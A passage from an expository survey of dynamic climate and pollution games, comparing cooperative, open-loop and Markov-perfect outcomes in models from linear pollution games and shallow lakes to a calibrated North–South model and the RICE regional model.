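and it equals the cooperative one when $\varphi' = (\rho+\delta)/n$. An extra unit of stock would then raise total emissions by $\rho+\delta$ a year while only $\delta$ of it decayed, so any small disturbance upwards would make the stock run away. For a smooth rule to keep the stock stable, total emissions must rise by less than $\delta$. The two requirements are compatible only in the limit as the discount rate goes to zero, which is the condition in Dockner and Long's result. In the two-country example, where nothing decays, smooth rules could bring the long-run stock down from 200 towards 100 but no further. In the five-power calibration, they could bring it from 3.7 to about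 3.5 trillion tonnes.

Dockner and Long warned against reading the result as a case for leaving countries alone. It assumes identical countries with complete information, and both must pick matching rules from infinitely many. The shape of the benefit function also matters. Wirl showed in 2007 that non-linear rules mitigate the problem only if the elasticity of marginal utility is increasing, according to Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw's *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2026).

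A more basic objection is that these rules cover only some stock levels. If a country pushed the stock outside that range, the others' rules would not specify what they do, so nobody could calculate whether that country would gain, and it is unclear in what sense the rules are best replies. Rowat (2006), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, therefore stopped giving each candidate rule its own range of stocks. When Jaakkola and Wagener require a continuous rule that covers every stock level, only the linear one remains in their calibration, with emissions set to zero where the line would make them negative.

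Rules that jump can cover every stock level, but some combinations of them leave payoffs undefined. Suppose the rules make the stock rise whenever it is below some level and fall whenever it is above. The stock should settle at that level, but the rules only make it rise or fall, so the usual mathematics gives no path for the stock and hence no payoff. Earlier papers excluded such combinations. Bernhard objected in 2024 that the rules open to one country then depend on what the others choose at the same moment, which a non-cooperative game does not allow.

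Jaakkola and Wagener define what happens at a jump. They treat the stock as switching very rapidly between the two sides and calculate the share of time it spends on each side from the speeds at which it moves. This gives every combination of rules a payoff. For games with a single stock, they prove that a country has exactly one best reply to almost any rules the others might follow, and that rapid switching never occurs in equilibrium.

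They then find all the symmetric equilibria of the pollution game, apart from any with infinitely many jumps. In one of them, the five powers emit heavily until the stock reaches 0.6 trillion tonnes, then immediately cut their emissions to the small amount that natural decay can absorb. If the stock rises above that level, all of them begin to emit more. At 0.65 trillion tonnes they jump to much higher emissions, and the stock heads for 3.7 trillion. No power wants to set off this rise, so each keeps its emissions low. The instability that ruled out the cooperative stock under smooth rules is now the deterrent. This works because the rule is different below 0.6 trillion tonnes, where emissions quickly bring the stock back up, so small downward disturbances do no lasting damage.

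The linear equilibrium is the worst of the equilibria in which welfare changes continuously with the stock. It achieves slightly more than half of the gain that cooperation would bring over ignoring the damage. The best equilibria achieve between 80 and 100 per cent of that gain, depending on the initial stock. In the best equilibrium starting from 0.5 trillion tonnes, the stock reaches 0.61 trillion in thirteen years and stays there. This is well below the cooperative long-run stock of 1.0 trillion, but the countries emit too much during those thirteen years, so the stock rises too quickly.

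Some equilibria are worse than the linear one when the stock is already large. If the other powers emit heavily, one power may be unable to stop the stock from rising even if it emits nothing. In that case, its best reply is to emit heavily too, even though all five would gain from stopping together.

Quoting only the linear equilibrium therefore puts the loss from non-cooperation near the upper end of its possible range. The good equilibria are not necessarily likely, however. The one that starts from 0.5 trillion tonnes requires each power to cut its emissions almost overnight to 0.12 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with 2 billion if it ignored the damage. Real economies cannot replace their power stations and vehicles that fast, and Jaakkola and Wagener say that modelling this would take more than one stock. The threat is also hard to believe, because after a small overshoot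 all the powers would do better if they agreed to overlook it and return to the target. Finally, with a trigger so close to the target, an error in measuring the stock could set off the slide. Jaakkola and Wagener conjecture, but do not prove, that their equilibria would survive a little random noise.

These rules depend only on the stock, not on who raised it. Countries can also use strategies that punish past behaviour directly. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) applies such strategies to the fish war.

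### Why Markov-perfect play looks better in a lake

Cai and colleagues compare the same three outcomes for a lake that several users pollute with phosphorus, such as farm runoff. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of its own discharge minus a loss that rises with the square of the phosphorus in the water. Unlike the atmosphere in the previous model, the lake has a tipping point. Phosphorus settles in the mud, and once the water is dirty enough, the mud releases it, which can keep the lake dirty.

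The table gives the stable long-run phosphorus densities when the amount of phosphorus in the mud is fixed at a low level.

| | Joint management | Open-loop | Markov-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, clean lake | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two users, dirty lake | does not occur | 3.81 | does not occur |
| Three users, clean lake | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Three users, dirty lake | does not occur | 4.56 | does not occur |

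Markov-perfect play is closer to joint management than open-loop play is here, the reverse of the ranking in the linear pollution game. If the lake ends up clean, the choice between the two hardly matters. With two users, welfare at the clean long-run state is −45 under both, compared with −44 under joint management. Most of the difference comes from lakes that start dirty, because they can stay dirty under open-loop play.

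The welfare figures imply a discount rate of about 4 per cent, which allows a rough conversion into equivalent consumption if discharges are treated as consumption. For two users who start with the dirtiest lake in the calculations, the loss relative to joint management is roughly 17 per cent under Markov-perfect play and more than 100 per cent under open-loop play.

This is partly because an open-loop commitment fixes the other users' discharges in advance. If those discharges are high, one user cannot clean the lake alone and has little reason to try. When discharges depend on the state of the lake, a fall in phosphorus can change how much the others discharge, so an equilibrium in which all users help clean the lake becomes possible.

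The other part is the choice of equilibrium. The rules that Cai and colleagues compute are non-linear and jump near the long-run state, so they resemble the better equilibria of Jaakkola and Wagener more than the linear one. Their method improves an initial guess until it stops changing, and it finds one equilibrium. They acknowledge that there may be others with higher welfare, and presumably there may be worse ones too. The table therefore shows that Markov-perfect play can come close to the optimum, but not that it is generally better than open-loop play. The linear pollution game is a clear counterexample to that broader claim.

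Cai and colleagues suggest that users induced to follow these rules might get close to the best outcome without regulation. But getting them all to choose these particular rules is itself a coordination problem.

With more phosphorus in the mud, the gap at the dirty state nearly disappears for a different reason. Even a joint manager who inherits a dirty lake now leaves it dirty, at a density of 4.65, because cleaning it is not worthwhile. Two users reach 4.68 under Markov-perfect play and 5.28 under open-loop play. A small gap therefore does not mean that the lake is in good condition.

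### Damage that cannot be undone

Some pollution stocks lose their ability to decay naturally, a problem studied in *The Irreversible Pollution Game* (Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou, 2022). Suppose each unit of stock does constant annual damage $\gamma_i$ to country $i$, and decay stops for good once the stock passes a threshold. The present value of the damage from one unit then rises from $\gamma_i/(\rho+\delta)$ to $\gamma_i/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\delta$ is the decay rate. If both rates are 2 per cent, it doubles from 25 to 50 times the annual damage. The increase applies to the whole existing stock as well as to new emissions, so the unit that crosses the threshold can do far more harm than the one before it.

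A planner counts this harm for every country and may stop at the threshold, while each country counts only its own share and may find it worthwhile to continue. Expectations matter even though damage per unit is constant on each side of the threshold. A country that believes the others will cross anyway expects its own restraint only to postpone the harm, but it may hold back if it expects them to do the same.

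Countries' behavior alone can also make damage irreversible. When Cai and colleagues let the phosphorus in the mud change over time, both joint management and the Markov-perfect equilibrium return the lake to a clean state from every starting point they show. Under open-loop play with two users, the lake recovers from some starting points but not others, and welfare drops abruptly at the boundary between them. With three users, the only long-run state under open-loop play is a dirty one. The lake is physically the same in all these cases, and the users could clean it if they acted together.

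### A tax that closes the gap

A tax on emissions can make each country behave as if it counted the damage abroad. With constant damage per unit, the right tax on country $i$ is the present value of the harm to everyone else:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\gamma_j}{\rho+\delta}$$

When damage rises with the stock, the tax also depends on how countries respond to each other. In the two-country example, let a constant tax $\tau$ on each unit of emissions lower the benefit from $m$ to $m-\tau$, and suppose that each country gets the revenue back as a fixed sum. A tax of 5 brings the long-run stock down to the cooperative level of 50 if play is open-loop. In the linear Markov-perfect equilibrium, the same tax leaves the stock at 100, and it takes a tax of 7.5 to reach 50. The higher tax has to offset both the damage each country ignores and its incentive to make the other one cut back. (A constant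 tax corrects only the long-run stock. To correct the whole path, the tax would have to change with the stock.)

*Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness* (Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues, 2025) derives a tax for natural assets such as forests. Each of $N$ places has an asset $Q_i$ that regrows at a constant rate, and the local authority chooses the rate $\alpha_i$ at which to deplete it. Residents care about their consumption $\alpha_i Q_i$, the local asset (with weight $\theta_i$) and a worldwide average of all the assets (with weight $\eta_i$). Utility is logarithmic. The average is geometric, so a 1 per cent increase in one place's asset raises it by $1/N$ per cent.

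An asset that is 1 per cent larger today stays 1 per cent larger for ever if depletion rates don't change. For the local authority, this is worth $(1+\theta_i+\eta_i/N)/\rho$ per cent of extra consumption for one year, where the three terms stand for consumption, the local asset and the world average. A planner replaces $\eta_i/N$ with $\bar\eta$, the average weight that people everywhere put on the world's assets. The resulting depletion rates are

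$$\alpha_i^{N} = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta_i+\eta_i/N} \qquad\qquad \alpha_i^{R} = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta_i+\bar\eta}$$

and the tax that makes them equal is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\bar\eta - \eta_i/N}{\rho} = \frac{1}{N\rho}\sum_{j\neq i}\eta_j$$

The second form shows that the tax depends only on how much people elsewhere value the world's assets, since the local authority already takes its own people's concern into account. As with pollution, a lower discount rate raises the tax.

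Suppose ten identical places have $\theta = \eta = 1$ and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Acting alone, each depletes its asset by 1.43 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent under the planner. The loss from non-cooperation is equivalent to about 7.5 per cent of consumption, and it rises towards 10 per cent as the number of places grows. Augeraud and colleagues call the difference in welfare a price of anarchy, although that term usually refers to a ratio.

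In this example, the tax $\tau_i$ is 30. The equations deduct $\tau_i$ times the depletion rate from utility, so the tax cannot be a percentage of the price, even though the paper introduces it as a rate between 0 and 1. At the planner's depletion rate of 1 per cent, the tax would reduce a place's utility as much as losing 26 per cent of its consumption, far more than the 7.5 per cent it gains from better management. The places therefore benefit only if they get the revenue back, and the model does not return it to them.

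The paper also reports that open-loop play depletes the assets faster than play that responds to their current size, but its open-loop formula leaves out the effect of a place's own asset on the world average. Including that effect makes the two depletion rates equal, because each authority chooses a constant rate and has no reason to change it when another place's asset grows or shrinks.

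## What does a North–South model with separate budgets find?

Boucekkine and colleagues (January 2025) find the equilibrium and both planners' optima in one model of a rich North and a poorer South, so the two losses can be measured separately. In September 2025, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues revised the model and added a calibration in *Differential Climate Games with Heterogenous Players*.

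### Two budgets and a two-part carbon stock

Explicit solutions require a simple production technology. One unit of the dirty input $K_i$ yields $A$ units of output in the North and $A\,h(R_a)$ units in the South. The function $h$ always stays below 1, so the South never catches up. It rises with $R_a$, the resources the North spends on giving the South better production technology. A second gift, $R_b$, makes the South's abatement more effective. With $C_i$ for consumption and $B_i$ for abatement, the two budgets are

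$$A K_1 = K_1 + C_1 + B_1 + R_a + R_b \qquad\qquad A\,h(R_a)K_2 = K_2 + C_2 + B_2$$

where country 1 is the North. Net emissions, with one bracket for each country, are

$$G = \left(\eta_K K_1 - \eta_B B_1^{\theta_1}\right) + \left(\eta_K K_2 - \eta_B\, g(R_b)\, B_2^{\theta_2}\right)$$

The exponents lie between 0 and 1, so each further unit of abatement removes less than the one before.

The climate part comes from a 2014 model by Golosov and colleagues. A share $\phi_L$ of emissions stays in the air for ever. Of the rest, a share $\phi_0$ stays for a while and decays at the rate $\phi$, and the remainder leaves at once. The stock $S$ therefore has a permanent part $P$ and a temporary part $T$:

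$$P' = \phi_L G \qquad\qquad T' = -\phi T + (1-\phi_L)\phi_0\, G \qquad\qquad S = P + T$$

Each country's welfare has the same form as before, where $\gamma_i$ is its vulnerability to the stock and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The planners weight the two countries equally.

### From a dynamic game to one problem per date

One more unit of emissions does country $i$ damage with a present value of $\gamma_i\Phi$, where the two terms of $\Phi$ stand for the permanent and the temporary part of the stock:

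$$\Phi = \frac{\phi_L}{\rho} + \frac{(1-\phi_L)\phi_0}{\rho+\phi}$$

Since damage is linear in the stock, this cost doesn't depend on past or future emissions, and the whole stream of damage can become a single charge on the date of emission. Mathematically, this means swapping the order of two integrals: instead of adding up the damage at each date from all past emissions, one adds up all the future damage from each date's emissions. Country $i$'s welfare becomes

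$$W_i = \text{constant} + \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left[u_i(C_i) - \gamma_i\Phi\, G\right]dt$$

The stock no longer appears inside the integral, so what countries do today doesn't affect their best choices tomorrow, and each date is a separate problem. The planners maximise $u_1(C_1)+u_2(C_2)-(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\Phi G$ at each date, subject to one budget or two. The equilibrium of the dynamic game is a series of one-period equilibria. It is both open-loop and Markov-perfect, although other Markov-perfect equilibria might exist.

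Boucekkine and colleagues call this the Integral Transformation Method. It avoids the differential equations that economists usually solve for such games, and it still works if technology changes over time or some functions are discontinuous. It needs linearity only in the stock, so production and abatement can have diminishing returns, although the solution may then have no simple formula.

### The solutions under logarithmic utility

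Let $d_i = \gamma_i\Phi\eta_K$ be the damage to country $i$ from one unit of the dirty input, and let $D = d_1 + d_2$. In the North a unit of input yields $A$ units of output, one of which replaces the input, so $A-1$ units are left over. One unit of consumption therefore needs $1/(A-1)$ units of input. Acting alone, the North consumes until the last unit is worth the damage it causes the North:

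$$\frac{1}{C_1} = \frac{d_1}{A-1}$$

A planner counts the damage to both countries and replaces $d_1$ with $D$. The same reasoning gives the other entries in the table.

| | Global planner | Restricted planner | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's consumption | $\frac{A-1}{D}$ | $\frac{A-1}{D}$ | $\frac{A-1}{d_1}$ |
| South's consumption | $\frac{A-1}{D}$ | $\frac{A h(R_a)-1}{D}$ | $\frac{A h(0)-1}{d_2}$ |
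| North's abatement | $\left[\frac{\eta_B\theta_1}{\eta_K}(A-1)\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\theta_1}}$ | same | same |
| South's abatement | $\left[\frac{\eta_B\theta_2 g(R_b)}{\eta_K}(A-1)\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\theta_2}}$ | the same formula with $A h(R_a)-1$ | the same formula with $A h(0)-1$ |
| Gift of production technology | none | some, if it is worth its cost | none |
| Gift of abatement technology | largest | in between | smallest |

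The three abatement gifts may be equal, for example when none is worth making.

Suppose that $A = 2$, that the South is 0.8 times as productive as the North, and that the production gift is switched off. Let one unit of dirty input do damage worth 1 to each country. Leaving abatement aside, the outcomes at each date are:

| | Global planner | Restricted planner | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's consumption | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
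| South's consumption | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dirty input, both countries | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| North's welfare | −1.69 | −1.69 | −2.00 |
| South's welfare | −1.69 | −2.20 | −2.51 |

Non-cooperation causes a loss of 36 per cent in equivalent consumption, and the lack of transfers causes a loss of another 29 per cent. Acting alone, each country counts only half the damage it does and burns twice as much as either planner would choose.

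Both planners use the same amount of dirty input, even though one of them leaves the South with much less to consume. With logarithmic utility, the input a country uses for its own consumption doesn't depend on its productivity. A more productive country gets more consumption from each unit of input, but its people value additional consumption less, and the two effects cancel. In equilibrium, each country uses $1/d_i$ units.

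The global planner shuts down production in the South, because the North gets more out of the same input, and supplies the South's consumption from the North. The North loses nothing, because it produces more while the South produces less, and total emissions stay the same. In the earlier example with fixed resources of 170 and 30 units, by contrast, every unit sent to the poor country left the rich country with one less. Boucekkine and colleagues prove that under logarithmic utility both countries are better off under the global planner than under the restricted one.

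### Where the under-provision appears

The North spends the same amount on abatement in all three outcomes, although a free rider would normally be expected to cut it. To pay for abatement the North has to produce more, which takes more dirty input, so the real cost of abatement is extra emissions. The North stops when the last unit of abatement removes exactly as much as producing it adds:

$$\eta_B\theta_1 B_1^{\theta_1-1} = \frac{\eta_K}{A-1}$$

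For any given level of consumption, everybody, including a selfish North and both planners, wants the lowest possible emissions, however much weight they give to damage abroad. The North free-rides by consuming too much.

The South also chooses the abatement that keeps emissions lowest, but that level depends on its technology, which depends on how much the North gives. If the North gives less, the South's abatement removes less carbon and takes more dirty input to pay for, so the South abates less in equilibrium.

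Only the restricted planner has the North give production technology to the South. Under the global planner, the South produces nothing, so the technology would be of no use there. In equilibrium, the North takes the South's input and abatement as given, so better technology would only raise the South's consumption, which does not benefit the North. The restricted planner transfers the technology because it is the only way to raise the South's consumption without burning more there.

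This gift also makes it unclear whether the South consumes too much in equilibrium. Ignoring damage abroad raises its consumption, but doing without the gift lowers it. Boucekkine and colleagues prove that the South over-consumes relative to the restricted planner's optimum if its technological lag is small enough:

$$1-h(0) < \frac{A-1}{A}\cdot\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2}$$

In the example, the limit is 0.25 and the lag is 0.2, so the condition holds. If the South instead starts at 0.7 of the North's productivity and the planner's gift would raise it to 0.95, the South consumes 0.4 in equilibrium and 0.45 under the restricted planner. Although it still uses twice as much input for its own consumption in equilibrium, it consumes less.

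The proof that total emissions are higher in equilibrium than under the restricted planner uses the same condition. The introduction to the January paper mistakenly said that emissions were lower in equilibrium, which contradicted a proposition in its appendix. The September revision corrects the sentence.

### The North can prefer the equilibrium

The ranking applies to the two countries' total welfare. In the example both countries lose by acting alone, but this changes if the South is more vulnerable. If a unit of dirty input does damage worth 0.5 to the North and 1.5 to the South, the planners' choices don't change, because total damage is still 2. In equilibrium, however, the North now consumes 2 and the South 0.4, and together they burn 2.67 units instead of 2.

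The North's welfare is −0.64 in equilibrium and −1.19 under either planner. The South's is −4.92 in equilibrium and −2.70 under the restricted planner. The loss from non-cooperation rises from 36 to 129 per cent in equivalent consumption, although the North is better off without cooperation.

If the cost of the gifts is small, the formulas imply that the North prefers the equilibrium to the restricted planner's optimum whenever it bears less than about 41 per cent of total damage, regardless of its productivity. A treaty that prescribed that optimum would then need to compensate the North, the richer country.

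### The September calibration

The calibration sets $A = 2.1$ and starts the South at half the North's productivity, with a ceiling of 0.9. The discount rate is about 4 per cent a year. A fifth of emissions stays in the air permanently and accounts for 59 per cent of the discounted damage. In the first case, damage is about 50 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide for each region. In the second, it is 25 dollars for the North and 75 for the South. Emissions in the table are per decade, and warming is the rise over twenty years.

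| | Global, 50/50 | Restricted, 50/50 | Equilibrium, 50/50 | Global, 25/75 | Restricted, 25/75 | Equilibrium, 25/75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's consumption | 20,240 | 20,240 | 40,481 | 12,650 | 12,650 | 50,601 |
| South's consumption | 20,240 | 16,265 | 1,840 | 12,650 | 10,147 | 767 |
| North's abatement | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| South's abatement | 10.9 | 6.8 | 0.009 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 0.009 |
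| Production gift | 0 | 137.7 | 0 | 0 | 108.8 | 0 |
| Abatement gift | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Emissions | 478 | 480 | 957 | 299 | 300 | 797 |
| Warming | 1.40°C | 1.41°C | 2.68°C | 0.80°C | 0.81°C | 2.30°C |
| North's welfare | 8.92 | 8.91 | 8.61 | 8.95 | 8.94 | 9.50 |
| South's welfare | 8.92 | 8.69 | 5.52 | 7.95 | 7.72 | 2.64 |

In both cases the South consumes far less in equilibrium than under the restricted planner. The condition for over-consumption fails because the South's lag, 0.5, is well above the limit, which is 0.26 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Equilibrium emissions are nevertheless about twice the restricted planner's level in the first case and 2.7 times that level in the second. The North is better off in equilibrium both when damage is 25 dollars and when it is 75 dollars.

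The equilibrium is also wasteful. With damages of 50 dollars each, the South uses 36,801 units of input to produce 38,641 units of output, which leaves it 1,840 to consume. The global planner halves world emissions, while total consumption falls by only 4 per cent.

Hardly any of that cut comes from abatement, which offsets about 0.14 per cent of gross emissions under the global planner. The rest comes from producing less, because the model has no clean substitute for the dirty input. Its results are therefore of little use for judging how much countries under-invest in clean energy.

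Boucekkine and colleagues say that they keep total damage constant between their two damage cases. This is true in dollars, but the damage parameters add up to 0.005 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, which is 60 per cent more. The dollar figures are the parameters multiplied by consumption under the global planner. Because that consumption is inversely proportional to the sum of the parameters, total damage is about 101 dollars whatever the parameters are.

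This explains why equilibrium emissions fall from 957 to 797 when damage becomes more unequal. If the parameters still added up to 0.005 and the South bore three quarters of the damage, equilibrium emissions would rise to about 1,275. The January paper held the sum constant in its numerical example and found that unequal vulnerability raised total emissions.

The reported warming looks too high. The figures imply a starting stock of about 802, which matches the billions of tonnes of carbon in the atmosphere around 2000. In the same unit, equilibrium emissions would be 96 billion tonnes a year, compared with 11.7 billion in 2035 without any climate policy in Budolfson and Dennig's model. The emissions would be much more plausible as tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which only 27 per cent is carbon, so the calibration has probably mixed the two units. Converting the emissions to carbon without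 changing anyone's choices would lower the twenty-year warming from 2.68 to about 0.7 degrees in equilibrium, and from 1.40 to about 0.2 degrees under the global planner. The ratio of equilibrium emissions to the planner's would stay the same.

Two smaller errors matter for reproducing the results. The parameter list gives the effectiveness of the South's abatement as rising from 0.2 to 0.5, but the results use 0.5 to 0.9. The restricted planner's formula for the South's input uses the South's productivity before the gift, but the reported numbers correctly use its productivity after the gift.

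### Is a technology gift a transfer?

With damages of 50 dollars each, the loss from non-cooperation is 470 per cent in equivalent consumption, and the loss from missing transfers is only 12 per cent. So non-cooperation seems to account for 94 per cent of the total welfare gap.

Most of the restricted planner's gain over the equilibrium has nothing to do with the climate. It comes from the planner's production gift, which costs the North 0.35 per cent of its output and raises what the South has left from each unit of input, after replacing that unit, from 0.05 to 0.88 units. Without the gift, the restricted optimum would be only 36 per cent better than the equilibrium in equivalent consumption, as in the worked example. Non-cooperation would then account for 17 per cent of the total gap and missing transfers for the other 83 per cent.

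The split therefore depends almost entirely on whether technology gifts count as cooperation or as transfers. They could count as cooperation because the South can't consume know-how directly, and because governments agree to share technology more readily than to send large sums of money. But the North pays for the gifts, and their main effect, like a transfer's, is to make the South richer.

The calibration probably sets the resources needed to transfer know-how much too low. The North produces nearly 39,000 units under the restricted planner, and a gift of just one would raise the South from 50 to 70 per cent of the North's productivity. If passing on know-how took so few resources, it would be hard to explain why poor countries are still poor.

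The production gift also shrinks as the South becomes more vulnerable to climate damage. When the South's vulnerability rises from the North's level to twice that level, the restricted planner's spending on production technology falls by almost a fifth, while spending on abatement technology barely changes. This happens because the gift has to come from extra production in the North, and the emissions from that production now do more harm.

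### Curvature and impatience

Boucekkine and colleagues also vary how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. They use the utility function $C^{1-\sigma}/(1-\sigma)$, in which a higher $\sigma$ means a faster fall and $\sigma = 1$ is the logarithmic case. The gap in final temperature between the equilibrium and the global planner's optimum is more than 5 degrees when $\sigma$ is below 0.5. It is less than 2 degrees near the logarithmic case and falls quickly towards zero when $\sigma$ is around 1.5. As a percentage, the gap is largest near the logarithmic case, at about 50 per cent.

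These results exaggerate the role of curvature. The North's consumption under either planner is

$$C_1 = \left(\frac{A-1}{D}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

and the term in brackets is 20,240 in the calibration. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.2 without changing the damage parameters therefore reduces consumption to about 3,900, and raising it to 1.5 reduces it to about 740. With $\sigma = 0.5$, consumption would be 410 million. The temperature gap nearly disappears at high values of $\sigma$ because the economy does.

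A fairer test would adjust the damage parameters to keep the planner's consumption the same. With equal damages, the North would then consume $2^{1/\sigma}$ times as much in equilibrium as under the planner, which is 4 times when $\sigma$ is 0.5, twice in the logarithmic case and 1.6 times when $\sigma$ is 1.5. Greater curvature still narrows the gap but does not eliminate it.

Another variation makes the South's discount rate 20 per cent higher than the North's. Both planners then let the South's consumption fall over time and the North's rise, because the South's future welfare counts for less and less in the sum. In equilibrium, each region's consumption would stay constant, but the South would consume more from the start because it cares less about future damage.

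### What if nobody knows the damage?

Governments may not know the damage parameters or even trust any probabilities for them. Boucekkine and colleagues model this with an imaginary opponent who chooses the parameters $\gamma_i$ to make the planner as badly off as possible. The opponent incurs a penalty of $\alpha(\gamma_i - \hat\gamma_i)^2$ for moving away from the best estimate $\hat\gamma_i$. A low $\alpha$ means a small penalty even for large departures, so it represents a planner who is very worried about being wrong.

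With equal damages and $\alpha = 100{,}000$, the global planner acts as if damage were about 1.8 times the best estimate. Emissions fall from 478 to 271 per decade and warming from 1.40 to 0.70 degrees.

Equilibrium emissions fall by more than the planner's, from 957 to about 460 by the paper's formulas, so they are 1.7 times the planner's instead of twice. The stock is larger in equilibrium, so a higher damage parameter would do more harm. The opponent therefore raises the parameter further, and each country's added caution about the worst case achieves part of the emissions cut that cooperation would bring.

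The planner also loses less welfare by being too cautious than by being too confident. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, worst-case damage is about 5.6 times the best estimate. If the planner prepares for the worst case but the best estimate is right, welfare is 37.4 instead of 41.8. If the planner trusts the best estimate but the worst case is true, welfare is 10.8 instead of 24.7, a loss about three times as large.

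The asymmetry follows from the payoff functions and would appear under any calibration. Suppose damage is $k$ times as high as the global planner believes. Each country's loss at each date is then

$$k - 1 - \ln k$$

If the planner instead believes damage to be $k$ times as high as it is, the loss is

$$\ln k - 1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

Underestimating damage always causes a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor. The loss is equivalent to 36 per cent of consumption when a planner believes damage is half its true level, and 21 per cent when the planner believes it is twice its true level. Non-cooperation also causes a 36 per cent loss in the worked example, because a country that ignores the half of the damage that falls abroad makes the same choices as a planner who underestimates all damage by half.

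### How much depends on the assumptions?

Production in this model is linear, so a country can always produce more by burning more, and only concern about the climate limits how much it burns. National budgets therefore restrict countries much less than fixed resources would. With diminishing returns, the global planner would normally keep some production in the South, and supplying the South from the North would no longer be free.

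The North's abatement would also no longer be the same in all three outcomes. In equilibrium the North produces more, so with diminishing returns another unit of output would take more dirty input. Each unit of abatement would then cause more emissions, and the North would abate less than the restricted planner would choose. The solution method would still work, but the results in the table of formulas would no longer hold.

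Treating the North and the South as single decision-makers assumes that the governments within each bloc already cooperate. Without gifts or abatement, $n$ identical countries would each burn $n$ times as much as the planner would choose, and each would lose $n - 1 - \ln n$ at each date. In equivalent consumption, that loss is 36 per cent for two countries and about 990 per cent for five. Losses this large show the limits of the simple payoff functions, in which only a country's own share of the damage limits what it burns.

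Boucekkine and colleagues defend linear damage as a reasonable approximation when the stock grows modestly, but in their calibrated equilibrium the stock grows by 86 per cent in twenty years. The approximation is therefore weakest for the equilibrium, which determines the size of the gap. Linear damage also rules out tipping points and any response by one country to the carbon another has emitted, both of which can change the gap considerably.

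The North gives no technology in equilibrium because it decides on its gifts at the same time as the South decides how much to burn and abate. If the South instead saw the gifts first and became more productive, it would still burn the same amount for its own consumption, but it would abate more and use less input per unit of abatement. This would benefit the North slightly.

In the calibration with equal damages, the formulas imply that this slight benefit would lead a North that moved first to give about 1.7 units of production technology and 1.3 units of abatement technology, purely out of self-interest. The South's consumption would rise from 1,840 to about 21,300, and the loss from non-cooperation would fall from 470 to about 67 per cent. World emissions would hardly change. A gift of three units has this effect only because technology is so cheap in the calibration, but the equilibrium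 with no gifts depends just as much on the assumption that nobody moves first.

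## How large is the gap in models fitted to the world economy?

In the North–South model, two blocs acting alone emit about twice as much as a planner would choose. The world has nearly 200 governments, and they differ greatly in size and in how much climate change harms them. Economists have therefore built models with ten or more regions and fitted them to data on output, population and emissions. The main models compare the equilibrium with the choice of a planner who sees no gain in redistribution, so they measure the loss from non-cooperation but not the loss from missing transfers.

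### The first comparison

*A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) uses the RICE model to compare three policies. Under the market policy, no country abates. Under the non-cooperative policy, each country chooses its own path of emission cuts, and the chosen paths form a Nash equilibrium. Under the cooperative policy, a planner with Negishi weights chooses for all countries, and countries make no payments to each other.

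The model has ten regions, but treating a region of many countries as one player would overstate how much those countries abate when each acts alone. Nordhaus and Yang therefore grouped the smaller countries by size and divided each group's benefit from abatement by the number of its members. A country in the group of 38 medium-sized ones counts 1/38 of the group's benefit and ignores benefits to the rest of the world.

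In 2000, the cooperative carbon tax is 6.19 dollars per tonne of carbon, or 1.69 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The average non-cooperative tax is 24 cents per tonne of carbon, about 4 per cent of the cooperative tax. Without cooperation, the European Union charges 86 cents, the United States 65, India 10 and the smallest countries 1 cent. Emissions cuts differ less than the taxes do because the first cuts are very cheap. Countries cut their emissions by 2.3 per cent when they act alone and by 9.7 per cent when they cooperate.

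Non-cooperative and cooperative policies both have a small effect on the climate. Without any policy, the world is 3.06°C warmer in 2100 than in the mid-nineteenth century. Non-cooperative policy lowers this warming by 0.09°C and cooperative policy by 0.22°C. The table gives the gains over the market policy, in billions of 1990 dollars discounted to 1990.

| | Acting alone | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
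| United States | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 3.6 | 46.3 |
| China | 8.7 | 39.4 |
| European Union | 7.9 | 28.5 |
| Former Soviet Union | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Rest of the world | 16.5 | 224.8 |
| Total | 42.5 | 343.8 |

Cooperation is worth 301 billion dollars more than acting alone. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future consumption is worth at least 33 times one year's consumption, which was around 17 trillion dollars in 1990. The loss from non-cooperation is therefore at most about 0.05 per cent in equivalent consumption.

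The United States loses 2.1 billion dollars by cooperating, because it would have to cut emissions a lot early on while its share of the world economy, and so of the benefits, declines. Other regions could compensate it with less than 1 per cent of their gain. Timing is a harder problem, because cooperation lowers cumulative consumption up to 2050 in every region except Japan. The rest of the world, which gains most in the end, is almost 100 billion dollars behind by then.

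These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate. When Nordhaus and Yang lowered it from 3 to 1 per cent, the cooperative carbon tax quadrupled and the cuts nearly doubled.

### RICE over six centuries

Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, return to the question with a later version of RICE. Each of twelve regions chooses how much to save and abate in every five-year period from 2020 to 2620. To find the open-loop equilibrium, Chen and Shi start from the cooperative plan and repeatedly let each region choose its best reply to the others' latest plans. The plans hardly change after about five rounds.

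In 2620 the world is about 6°C warmer than before industrialisation in the equilibrium, and about 3°C warmer under a planner with Negishi weights. This gap is far wider than in Nordhaus and Yang's 1996 figures, mainly because it is measured five centuries later. In their model, the temperature difference between non-cooperative and cooperative policies grew from 0.13°C in 2100 to 0.29°C in 2200.

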